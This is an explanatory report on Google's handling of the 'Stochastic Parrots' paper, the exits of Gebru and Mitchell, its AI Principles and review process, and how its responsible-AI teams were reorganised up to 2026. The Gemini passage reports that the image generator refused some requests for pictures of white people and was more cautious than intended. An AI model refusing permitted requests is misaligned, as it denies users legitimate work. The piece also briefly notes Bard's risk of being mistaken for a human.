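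Bender and colleagues criticized large language models partly for their energy use. They cited an estimate by Emma Strubell and others at the University of Massachusetts that an automated search for a better Transformer design had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. Bender and colleagues also objected to how the environmental harm is distributed. People in the Maldives, where rising seas are a threat, bear some of the harm from ever larger English models, while nobody builds comparable models for Dhivehi, their language.

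"Stochastic Parrots" also argued that training data had grown too large for anyone to examine. A huge collection of web text need not be diverse, because some groups write much more of it than others. OpenAI chose GPT-2's training pages by following links from Reddit, where 67 percent of American users were men and 64 percent were aged 18 to 29. Filters can then remove more of what minority groups write. Bender's team used the term "documentation debt" for data that nobody documented at the start and that is now too large to document. They advised developers to set a budget for documentation and collect only as much text as it would cover.

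Language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings, but a model's training text contains only the forms. The researchers concluded that a model cannot learn meaning from that text and combines words by probability alone, as "a stochastic parrot". Readers nevertheless assume that fluent text is intended to mean something, and may act on it. In 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his Arabic "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew.

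### Which arguments have held up

*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), which Jeff Dean co-wrote, found that the energy estimate was 88 times too high. Patterson (2022), in *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training*, explained that Strubell's team had assumed less efficient hardware and data centres than Google's, which raised the figure about fivefold. They had also assumed that the search trained thousands of full-size models, when it had used a small stand-in task. That assumption raised the figure by a further factor of 18.7. The search had emitted about 3.2 tonnes.

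The broader concern still held after the correction. The paper Dean co-wrote estimated that training GPT-3 had used 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity and emitted 552 tonnes, nearly twice the mistaken figure. Bender and colleagues had also said that running a widely used model could take far more energy than training it, and this proved correct. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) quotes Google's measurement that the median text prompt in the Gemini app uses 0.24 watt-hours. A billion such prompts a day would use 240 megawatt-hours, matching GPT-3's training in less than six days. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) puts the emissions from that median prompt at 0.03 grams, a tiny amount for any one user. That figure is reduced to account for the clean electricity Google buys, and it excludes image and video generation, which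 generally takes much more energy.

Patterson predicted that the global carbon footprint of AI training would shrink if developers adopted efficient models, chips and data centres. But Google's total emissions, which cover far more than AI, rose 48 percent between 2019 and 2023. In its 2024 environmental report, the company attributed the rise mainly to data centres and suppliers.

The paper's argument about training data has held up best. Dodge and colleagues' study of T5's training data later supported its warning about filters. Developers mostly ignored its advice to collect less data, and even VaultGemma, a small model, was trained on far more text than any team could read.

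The paper's claim about meaning includes a prediction about readers and a theory of models. Blake Lemoine's belief in 2022 that LaMDA was sentient is the kind of mistake Bender's team predicted. The theory is more doubtful. The paper's evidence included a 2019 study by Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao, in which BERT scored 77 percent on a test of reasoning about arguments but fell to chance once the researchers removed misleading word cues. Later experiments found more structure inside models. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small Transformer only on lists of moves in Othello. The network built an internal record of the board, and when the researchers altered that record, its predicted moves changed to match. It had therefore learned something about the situation its text described. Bender's own definition of meaning also requires an intention to communicate, which no experiment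 of this kind could detect.

Michael Lissack's *The Slodderwetenschap (Sloppy Science) of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) attacked the paper as advocacy that listed harms without weighing benefits. The published version discusses some benefits, such as better captions for deaf people, but only briefly. Lissack agreed with two of the paper's main points, that nobody can explain in human terms how such models produce their output, and that users easily mistake coherence for truth.

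### From the submission to Gebru's exit

The group submitted the paper in October 2020. On Thursday 19 November, Megan Kacholia, a vice president at Google Research, told Gebru in a meeting called at short notice that the authors had to retract it by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. Gebru told MIT Technology Review (2020) that she spent the holiday writing a six-page response to the objections she could gather, and asked for a conversation. Kacholia replied the following Monday, asking her to confirm that she had either withdrawn the paper or removed the Google employees' names.

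Gebru then set conditions for staying. According to Dean, who ran the research division, she wanted to know who he and Kacholia had consulted and exactly what each person had said. On 1 December she also wrote to an internal mailing list, Brain Women and Allies. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed the message in full. In it, she told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because nobody in charge was accountable for the results, and suggested seeking pressure from outside the company.

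Her employment ended the next day. According to her tweets, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Google AI ethicist says she was fired after challenging company on diversity* (2020), she received an email saying that Google could not meet her demands and respected her decision to leave. The email added that parts of her message to the mailing list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

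Dean wrote to staff on 3 December, and Platformer published that email too. He objected that the paper discussed the environmental impact of large models but left out later research showing much greater efficiency, and that it raised concerns about bias but left out recent work on reducing it. He also objected that the authors had submitted it without waiting for the review. Employees disputed his account in a letter that VentureBeat (2020) reported on 7 December.

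| Point | Dean's account | Gebru and her supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Reviewers had one day, and the rule was two weeks | Her manager and a subject expert approved the paper, and nearly 30 colleagues had assessed it |
| Feedback | The authors learned why the paper fell short | Managers gave nothing in writing, and read objections aloud from a confidential document |
| Revision | Not mentioned | More than a month remained to revise the paper |
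| Exit | She resigned | Google fired her |

Dean's objection about energy was partly right, since the 284-tonne figure was wrong. But the detailed correction appeared in April 2021, five months after the order to retract, so Gebru could not have cited it. His objection about bias is harder to check because the public version cites work from January 2021, so it differs from the draft that Google's reviewers read. The published paper devotes much more space to finding bias than to reducing it, and LaMDA's later gains from fine-tuning show that reduction was worth discussing. An author could fix both the energy and bias problems with a few paragraphs.

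### Whether she resigned

Gebru denied that she had resigned, although some reference sites state that both sides described her exit as a resignation. "I hadn't resigned," she wrote in a tweet reproduced in Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru*. She explained that she would take her name off the paper if Google met her conditions, and that otherwise she could "work on a last date". In NPR's *Google Researcher Discusses Departure* (2020), she said that Google was saying she had resigned, "but I obviously didn't".

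Gebru and Google agree that she set conditions and raised the possibility of leaving. She expected to discuss a date after her holiday, but Google treated her message as a resignation and made it effective at once. Platformer did not publish the message with her conditions, so outsiders can't check its exact wording. Because Google ended her employment immediately and referred to her email to colleagues, her exit looks more like a dismissal than an ordinary resignation.

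### The staff response, and Mitchell's dismissal

By 15 December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 people elsewhere had signed a petition calling Gebru's departure censorship and retaliation. Sundar Pichai apologised that the departure had led some employees to doubt their place at Google, and promised to investigate. Fortune (2020) reported that on 16 December the Ethical AI team wrote to him that it had lost trust in Kacholia and wanted her out of its chain of command. The campaign group No Tech For Tyrants organised a petition against Google's recruitment that quoted a demand for a clear commitment to academic freedom.

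Mitchell publicly criticised how Google had treated Gebru. In January 2021 the company locked her account. Axios reported that she had used automated scripts to search her messages for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. Google said an account had copied thousands of files and shared them outside the company. It dismissed Mitchell on 19 February, citing several violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including the removal of confidential documents and other employees' private data. Both explanations could be true, because an employee can break a security rule while collecting evidence of mistreatment. Outsiders have not seen the files, so they cannot judge whether Google would have dismissed anyone else for the same conduct.

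On the same day, Dean announced the outcome of the inquiry into Gebru's exit. He apologised for how Google had handled it and promised to link senior managers' performance reviews partly to diversity goals, change how Google dealt with sensitive departures, and simplify the approval of research papers. Google did not publish the inquiry's findings, and the announcement left open whether managers had been right to block the paper.

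A day earlier, Google had put Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering, in charge of a new centre that brought together the Ethical AI team and other groups working on responsible AI. She reported to Dean, so the team no longer worked under Kacholia.

Several employees left. David Baker, a director who worked on user safety, and Vinesh Kannan, an engineer, had resigned over Gebru's treatment by early February 2021. Samy Bengio, Gebru's manager, announced his departure that April. His farewell note did not mention the dispute, but Gebru had said he was horrified by it. Alex Hanna and Dylan Baker of the Ethical AI team left in early 2022 for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru had founded two months earlier.

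### The "sensitive topics" review

Three weeks after Gebru's exit, Dave and Dastin's *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (Reuters, 2020) reported that Google had added a stage to its review of papers. The standard review looked for problems such as trade secrets. The new stage, which employees said had begun in June 2020, required researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing certain subjects. The story listed dozens of these subjects, including China, the oil industry, religion, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services.

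They described three papers that changed under review:

- A manager told the authors of a paper on recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone". The draft warned that such systems could promote disinformation and political polarisation. The published version stated that they could promote accurate information and fairness, and no longer mentioned Google's products.
- A paper on understanding foreign languages softened a reference to mistakes by Google Translate.
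- A study showed that language models could reproduce private data and a page of a Harry Potter novel. The authors removed a discussion of how this might break copyright or European privacy law.

The three examples are stronger evidence of interference than general complaints because the reporters could compare drafts, or accounts of drafts, with the final text. In the first, reviewers changed a scientific claim about harm into nearly its opposite. The third, which Bender and colleagues cite for its results on private data, shows that Google did let its staff publish uncomfortable findings about language models. The researchers exchanged more than 100 emails with reviewers and published a revised paper. Gebru said she was never given that chance.

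Dave and Dastin could not determine whether Gebru's paper had gone through the sensitive topics review. Google runs a separate review under its AI Principles, its published rules for AI work, and its outline of that process says reviewers consider new research papers. A council of senior executives decides cases that could affect several products. A paper could therefore face objections from several groups without its authors knowing which group had raised them.

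In February 2021, executives told staff that the rules would change. According to a recording that Reuters heard, Dean called the sensitive topics review confusing. Maggie Johnson, the research division's chief operating officer, said teams were testing a questionnaire to identify risky projects and most papers would need no extra vetting. The changes promised researchers clearer rules but left the final decision with Google.

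### Ordinary review or selective review

Google's position is that its objection to the paper was quality control. Any employer can refuse to put its name to a weak paper, and Dean pointed out that Google had approved dozens of papers by Gebru and her Google co-authors. The division's researchers had also published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. These numbers are evidence against the idea that Google suppressed critical research in general.

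Critics argue that Google enforced the rules selectively. According to Information Age, Google researcher Nicolas Le Roux said reviewers had checked his papers for sensitive material but never for the quality of the literature review. Members of Gebru's team said nearly half of all papers reached the internal reviewers with a day's notice or less. If that is right, lateness cannot explain why Google blocked "Stochastic Parrots".

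The order itself supports the critics. Managers told the group to withdraw the paper or remove the Google names. Removing the names would have cut the paper's link to the company without filling any gaps in the literature it cited, so Google seems to have been worried about its reputation as well as about quality. According to Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*, FAccT's reviewers accepted the paper nine days after Gebru's exit. They applied a different standard from Google's, but their decision makes it hard to argue that the paper was too poor to publish.

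One case cannot show how often this happens. An independent reviewer would need Google's internal records for several hundred papers, including each paper's topic, the notice given, the objections and the decision. Google has not released those records. If Google rejected papers critical of its products more often than other papers of similar quality submitted equally late, the critics would be right about the review system as well as this case.

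A second dispute was similar in some ways. In March 2022 Google dismissed Satrajit Chatterjee, a researcher who had challenged a *Nature* paper by colleagues on using AI to design computer chips. The New York Times reported that Google had refused to publish the rebuttal he wrote with others. Google said it had dismissed him with cause and that the rebuttal did not meet its standards. His criticism concerned a technical claim, not ethics or bias.

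The limits reported in 2023 had a commercial purpose. That February, three months after ChatGPT appeared, Dean told staff that Google would hold back papers on its AI discoveries until it had turned them into products, Nitasha Tiku and Gerrit De Vynck reported in the Washington Post. In 2025 the Financial Times reported a six-month embargo on Google DeepMind's strategically valuable papers about generative AI. Google Research has continued to publish detailed papers on model design, including those on Titans and Nested Learning, which suggests that it is under looser limits.

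Both kinds of restriction affect how to read the division's research, and the greater problem is research that is never published. Removing a sentence about legal risk doesn't make a paper's measurements wrong, and outsiders can often repeat an experiment. But when Google's researchers have published nothing about a possible harm in a Google product, readers cannot tell whether the researchers found nothing, never looked, or could not publish what they found.

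## How Google moved its AI and responsibility teams, 2023 to 2026

In November 2020, a vice president at Google Research could order the leaders of the Ethical AI team to withdraw a paper because the team worked under her. Since then, Google has repeatedly changed who its AI researchers and reviewers report to. The table lists the main moves.

| Date | Who moved | From | To | Google's stated reason |
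|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Responsible Innovation, which reviewed AI projects | A separate central team | Office of Compliance and Integrity | More centralised governance |
| April 2023 | Google Brain | Google Research | Google DeepMind | Faster progress |
| Early 2024 | Most of Responsible Innovation | Office of Compliance and Integrity | Trust and Safety, in global affairs | To put the work at the centre of Trust and Safety |
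| April 2024 | Remaining model builders and the responsible AI teams | Google Research | Google DeepMind | One place for model building; researchers closer to the models |
| September 2026 | AI Responsibility team, about 90 people | Google DeepMind | Global affairs | Part of a wider reorganisation |

### April 2023: Google Brain joins DeepMind

On 20 April 2023 Pichai and Hassabis told staff that Google Brain and DeepMind would become one unit, and both gave speed as a reason. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) also said he wanted simpler decision-making. Neither mentioned ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released less than five months earlier, but Alba and Love described the merger as an attempt to catch up with it. Their account is convincing, partly because Alphabet had begun tying DeepMind to its products before the merger. In February 2023 Alphabet announced it would stop listing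 DeepMind among its "Other Bets", the ventures with little immediate effect on the business, and would count it as a corporate cost.

Google employees typically saw DeepMind as a place for ideas without direct use in products, such as its Go-playing program, while Google Brain had helped produce the Transformer. Hassabis took charge of both, and a new Scientific Board under Koray Kavukcuoglu, a DeepMind research leader, would oversee the direction of research. Eli Collins and Zoubin Ghahramani, who had presented LaMDA to the public in 2021, joined the new unit's leadership.

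Pichai called Jeff Dean's new job as chief scientist an elevated role. Two people familiar with the matter told Alba and Love that Dean was leaving management and would no longer oversee large teams. Dean reported directly to Pichai and first led work on a series of models that handle images as well as text, which became Gemini.

The people who built Google's most capable models now reported to Hassabis, while Responsible AI, whose researchers studied bias and harm, stayed in Google Research under James Manyika. Employees told Bloomberg at the time that Google was making compromises on misinformation and other harms to catch up with OpenAI, and that the rush had demoralised them.

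### The AI Principles and how reviews worked

Google also had a process for reviewing AI projects, which grew out of an employee protest. In 2017 and 2018 the company developed software to analyse drone footage for the US military's Project Maven. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reported that thousands of employees signed a petition against the work in April 2018 and dozens resigned the next month. On 7 June Pichai published the AI Principles.

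Seven of the principles were aims. AI should benefit society, avoid unfair bias, be safe, answer to people, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards and be available only for uses that fit the other principles. Google also named four kinds of technology that it would not design or deploy:

- technology likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
- weapons, and other technology whose main purpose is to injure people
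- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technology whose purpose conflicts with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

Pichai said Google would continue to work with armies in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue, according to AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018).

To apply the principles, Google set up a review with three levels. The Responsible Innovation team, which Jen Gennai founded in 2018, made the first assessment. It included social scientists, ethicists, lawyers and human rights specialists, some of them part-time. The second level was a group of senior experts from across Alphabet, and the third was the council of senior executives, which decided the hardest cases. In its best-known early refusal, Google held back a general-purpose facial recognition service.

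Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) describes the method in most detail. Reviewers estimated a risk by multiplying the size of a harm by how likely and how frequent it was. Suppose they rate an insulting photo caption at 1 and a missed cancer at 1,000. A caption tool that insults one user in 50 and has a million uses a day scores

1 × 0.02 × 1,000,000 = 20,000

A program that misses one cancer in every 10,000 scans and reads 5,000 scans a day scores

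1,000 × 0.0001 × 5,000 = 500

The captions are the larger risk by this method. If a reviewer rated a missed cancer at 100,000 instead, the scan reader would score 50,000 and become the larger risk. The method therefore depends on a judgement about how harms compare, which cannot be calculated. Google also asked reviewers to count the harm of not launching, for example when a medical tool could reach patients who have no doctor.

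Reviewers could approve a project, approve it with recommendations, or ask the team to rework it. Google said that most projects passed if the team followed the reviewers' suggestions. For datasets and models, the usual request was to publish a data card or model card. Mitchell, Gebru and their co-authors had proposed these documents in 2018, and Google's reviews routinely led to them in the year after the company dismissed Mitchell.

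### Three cases from the reviews

The reviewers loosened their restrictions on image generators over time. In 2022 Google had two models, Parti and Imagen, that produced pictures from written descriptions. Reviewers feared deepfakes, pornography and stereotypes, so Google blocked all pictures of people, even in internal tests. Employees were disappointed because similar models from other companies could draw people.

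The researchers then generated 20,000 artificial faces and found that an existing classifier could pick out the photorealistic ones. After that, Google let employees generate non-photorealistic images of people. It still withheld Imagen from the public, partly because the model tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match jobs to Western gender stereotypes. By the following year, Google had agreed to offer photorealistic images of people, with filters and strict testing. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) explains that the reviewers weighed the risk of deepfakes against the benefit to small businesses and creators.

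The LaMDA chatbot had gone through eleven reviews by the end of 2022, the year Blake Lemoine said it was sentient. In Bard's reviews, testers looked for situations in which users might mistake the chatbot for a person, a risk that LaMDA's ratings had missed. Google then limited how far Bard could claim to be human.

Google's reviewers could not necessarily stop a launch. In April 2023, Nico Grant and Karen Weise reported in the New York Times that two reviewers had recommended blocking Bard because they thought its answers were inaccurate and dangerous. According to the newspaper's sources, Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai said that reviewers were not supposed to decide whether Bard went ahead because it was an experiment, and that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added further risks to the review.

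The principles needed a lot of interpretation. In the rule on surveillance, for example, the word could mean anything from a doorbell camera to a government tracking its critics. Google consulted Business for Social Responsibility, which advises companies on human rights, and decided that an acceptable use must at least be legitimate, legal, necessary and proportionate. Reviewers were to ask what the technology would do and who would use it, then what safeguards it needed, such as blurring faces. They applied an early version of this guidance to Dynamic World, a nearly live map of land use made from satellite images, and decided that its environmental value outweighed the possible harm.

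### Early 2024: Google splits the review team

In 2023 the reviewers completed more than 500 reviews, over twice as many as the year before, and most concerned generative AI. Google responded by spreading the work out. Some product groups ran their own reviews, and Google said it was integrating the central team's tasks into different departments and its general system for managing business risks.

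At the end of January 2024, Paresh Dave reported in Wired that Google had split up Responsible Innovation and that Gennai had left. About 90 percent of the team went to Trust and Safety, according to Digital Watch's news digest *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. Employees doubted that Google could keep its promise to develop AI responsibly, and it was unclear who would carry out the reviews. Google replied that the work would continue and that the move put responsible AI at the centre of its Trust and Safety efforts.

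Digital Watch also reported that most teams did not have to consult Responsible Innovation, although Google wrote in its 2023 report that it reviewed all generative AI projects. The first claim may describe a general company rule, and the second a stricter practice for generative AI. Google has not published enough to confirm either claim.

The split was less abrupt than it looked because Google had already described its plan to disperse the work. Trust and Safety was also used to enforcing rules on products with very large numbers of users, which was a practical advantage. Still, Google dissolved the only team whose whole job was to apply the principles just as demand for its reviews doubled. A specialist in abuse or fraud may not see an ethical question as part of the job, and nobody outside Google can tell whether that has happened.

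### April 2024: responsible AI leaves Google Research

Weeks later, Gemini's image generator produced pictures of Black and Asian people in uniform when asked for a German soldier of 1943, and it refused some requests for pictures of white people. Google stopped it from generating images of people on 22 February 2024. Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible, explained that Google had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong, and that the model had become more cautious than intended.

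Google's reviewers knew in 2022 that Imagen favoured lighter skin, and the 2024 system, built on a later version of Imagen, overcorrected. Finding the original bias took knowledge of bias, but to catch the overcorrection, testers would have needed to try the corrected system on historical requests before release, which requires access to the model while it is changing.

Pichai told staff that the image generator's results were "completely unacceptable" and promised structural changes, better launch processes and more red-team testing. All three appeared in his note of 18 April 2024, in which he moved the responsible AI teams and the remaining teams that built large models from Google Research to Google DeepMind. He did not mention the image generator in the note, so its link to the move is an inference from the timing and the similar wording. Other reasons for the move included the cost of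 computing power and a wish to give Google's product groups a single place to get models.

The teams that left were successors to the group at the centre of the 2020 dispute. Marian Croak's centre, which took in the Ethical AI team in 2021, had become Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology. PAIR's best-known researchers belonged to it. Google Research continued some of this kind of work, publishing Agile Deliberation, the tool for content moderators, in 2025 and its agenda for the privacy of AI agents in 2026.

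Pichai ended the note by warning staff that Google was a business and that they should not use it to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". The day before, Google had dismissed 28 employees after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government. A similar dispute with staff in 2018 had led Google to write its AI Principles.

### February 2025: Google removes the list of barred uses

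On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the seven aims with three broad headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. It also deleted the list of technologies it would not pursue. Manyika, who oversees Google Research, and Hassabis announced the change. They wrote that countries were competing to lead in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that share those values should work together on AI that supports national security, among other goals.

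Google (2025) said it would still act in line with international law and human rights, and would assess whether the benefits of each project substantially outweigh the risks. It would also consider whether a customer wanted custom research or a widely available product. Very little of this was new. The 2018 principles already included weighing benefits against risks and considering how unusual a technology was and how closely Google was involved, but Google now applied this weighing to every project.

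| Use that Google ruled out in 2018 | Position since February 2025 |
|---|---|
| Technology likely to cause overall harm | Much the same: Google weighs benefits against risks |
| Weapons | No separate rule; Google weighs benefits against risks, within international law |
| Surveillance that violates accepted norms | No separate rule; human rights principles still apply |
| Technology whose purpose conflicts with international law or human rights | Still excluded in substance |

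The difference matters most for weapons, because international law permits most of them. Under the 2018 rules, for example, reviewers had to reject a contract for software that helps a missile recognise its target, however strong the case for it. They can now approve such a contract if they conclude that the software lawfully protects soldiers and civilians and that these benefits substantially outweigh the danger.

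Human Rights Watch objected that a leading company was abandoning limits it had set for itself. Margaret Mitchell told Bloomberg that the change erased the work of many people inside and outside Google, and predicted that the company would now deploy technology that can kill people directly. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, said he was glad of the change because American companies should support the soldiers who protect them. *Google Joins AI Peers In Military Work*, an article from Ng's education company, deeplearning.ai, presents Google as following other companies. OpenAI and Meta had both relaxed their limits on military use in 2024.

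The disagreement is partly about war and partly about rules. A flat ban lets employees and journalists check a company's conduct, since a single weapons contract would break it. It is almost impossible for outsiders to judge whether Google has weighed benefits and risks properly, because its reasoning is private. Google can answer that the old ban covered only technology whose main purpose was to injure. The 2018 rules would probably have allowed the US Defense Department's purchase of Gemini, a general-purpose assistant that it began offering its staff for unclassified work in December 2025. That deal therefore isn't evidence that Google's conduct has changed, although the rewrite has clearly changed what the company may do.

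### What the progress reports count

Google has published a yearly report on its responsible AI work since 2019, and the people responsible for it have changed along with the organisation. Laurie Richardson, the vice president for Trust and Safety, signed the Google (2024) edition, which describes a product's path through four stages: research, design, govern and share.

By the February 2026 edition, Google DeepMind was responsible for approving the new models it built. Google (2026) describes a Launch Review forum inside that unit that makes the first decision on whether a model may be released. Products that use the models go through separate checks, including a central review by risk experts. The AGI (artificial general intelligence) Futures Council, made up of senior managers and members of Alphabet's board, is above both. Unlike the executive council of 2018, it includes people who don't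 manage the company from day to day.

By its own count, Google ran more than 350 adversarial (red-team) testing exercises in 2025, roughly one a day, which is evidence of effort. Digital Watch's *Google outlines progress in responsible AI development* describes the testing as a combination of automated attacks and expert review, based on Google's own account.

The figure does not include what the exercises found. A company that found 200 serious faults and repaired them all before launch could truthfully report the same 350 exercises as one that found 200 and repaired 20. A reader would also need to know how many products went untested and how often a result delayed or cancelled a launch. Google has occasionally given that kind of information, as when it explained in 2022 why it was withholding Imagen.

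Google also reports different headline figures from year to year, which makes trends hard to follow. It counted ethics reviews for 2022 and 2023, while the Google (2025) edition lists more than 300 research papers, $120 million for AI education, and certification of the Gemini app and other products under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The certification is the strongest evidence of these because an outside auditor has to grant it. But auditors check that a company has suitable procedures and follows them, and do not measure how often the Gemini app gives harmful answers.

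The reports may still be accurate, but a company that writes its own report chooses what to count and has little reason to publish numbers that make it look careless. The Stanford-led transparency index is a better guide to how Google compares with other companies because it applies the same 100 questions to each, though it too measures what companies disclose, not how safe their models are.

### August 2026: Dean leaves and Hassabis becomes chair

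On 5 August 2026 Google announced its largest change of AI leadership since 2023. Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Kavukcuoglu, by then the unit's chief technology officer and Google's chief AI architect, took charge of it as senior vice president, according to AFP's *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026).

Dean left the same day to found the company Discovery Loop with Oriol Vinyals, Quoc Le and Sanjay Ghemawat. *Google DeepMind shakeup* (Constantin, 2026) described Dean and Vinyals as the co-leads of Gemini. Noam Shazeer, who had shared that job, had left for OpenAI in June, so Gemini lost three of its technical leaders in one summer.

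Those who left had done much of Google Brain's early work. Ghemawat designed MapReduce with Dean. Le and Vinyals co-wrote the 2014 paper on sequence-to-sequence models, a precursor to the Transformer's encoder and decoder, and Le also co-wrote the chain-of-thought paper. In 2023 Pichai had listed sequence-to-sequence models among the achievements that justified the merger.

Discovery Loop plans to automate the cycle in which scientists propose an idea, test it and learn from the result. It will start with machine learning and then try fields such as chip design and drug discovery, according to The Indian Express' *Meet Discovery Loop, AI startup launched by Google DeepMind’s top researchers* (2026). Vinyals acknowledged that current models are not very good at coming up with new ideas to try. Google is a founding investor, and it will supply cloud computing and work with Discovery Loop on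 machine learning software. Google's shares fell 4 percent after the announcement.

Dean's departure affects Google Research less directly than Google DeepMind, because he had not run Google Research since 2023. But his post covered both units, and he was the most senior person whose career linked the old research division with the Gemini teams. Hassabis, whose new title covers all of Alphabet, comes from DeepMind.

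### September 2026: the AI Responsibility team goes to global affairs

Later in August, the press reported that Google DeepMind would also lose its AI Responsibility team. About 90 people were to join global affairs in early September, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Global affairs handles Google's lobbying, public policy and legal matters. It also includes Trust and Safety, which had absorbed most of Responsible Innovation two and a half years earlier.

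Some employees feared that the team would lose independence and find it harder to spot risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, by the whistleblower advocacy group Blueprint for Free Speech, repeats those concerns and adds one about access. Helen King, who leads responsibility work at Google DeepMind, sought to reassure staff about their access to models and computing power and their freedom to publish.

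It is sensible for a responsibility team to ask for early access to models, computing power and permission to publish. A team that sees a model only in its final week can suggest a warning label but not a change to the training data. Testing a large model takes thousands of runs, so a team without computing power depends on the results that the model's builders choose to share. If the team cannot publish, its findings reach only people who have a reason to keep them quiet.

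Some of the 90 are probably former Google Research staff, but it is unknown how many, so the evidence does not show that this move reversed the 2024 decision to transfer researchers from Google Research to Google DeepMind. Google has not published a list of the team's members, and Google DeepMind had its own responsibility staff before 2024. PAIR's researchers still gave Google DeepMind as their affiliation in 2026, but their papers do not list the teams they belong to.

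### Nearer to the models, or further from independence

Google argued that moving its responsible AI teams in with the model builders in 2024 would give them better access to the models. Researchers who see a model early can change it more easily, which is also why Raji and her colleagues recommended auditing during development. Earlier and closer testing could have caught the fault in Google's image generator, for example.

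Critics worry that responsibility researchers who work for the teams building AI models will find it hard to object. Google DeepMind wanted to release models quickly, and its six-month embargo on some papers suggests that researchers who moved there from Google Research faced stricter limits on publication.

If moving the responsibility teams closer to model development had worked as Pichai hoped, Google should have published better safety information alongside new models. Eleven months after the move, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, then published one with little detail three weeks later. One late document is weak evidence about the quality of the underlying safety work, but it counts against the claim that the move gave Google clearer accountability.

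Google Research's distance from the product groups did not protect Gebru, because the people who controlled her work and the release of her paper were in the same chain of command.

The 2026 move fits neither argument well. If responsibility work belongs near the models, Google had little reason to move the team away. Independence is a better justification, because reviewers should not report to the people whose work they review. Internal auditors in many large companies report to a committee of the board for that reason. But global affairs also defends Google to governments and courts. A team there may find it easier to criticise Google DeepMind but harder to publish findings a regulator could use against the company.

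The team's department matters less than whether the team can delay a release and whether its objections reach someone who does not benefit from the launch. The Launch Review forum stayed with Google DeepMind, so the team's influence depends on whether the forum must hear it and on who settles disagreements. Google could remove much of the doubt about that influence by giving the team the right to appeal to the AGI Futures Council and publishing the number of appeals each year.

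Outsiders can check only one of King's three assurances, the one on publication. They could compare how many critical papers about Google's own models the team's members publish in the two years before and the two years after September 2026. A sharp fall would support the employees' fears, though it could also happen because researchers leave or change subjects, and papers take months to appear. Only people inside Google can see what access and computing power the team has, so outsiders will have to take the company's word on those two promises unless staff speak publicly or Google lets in an independent auditor.
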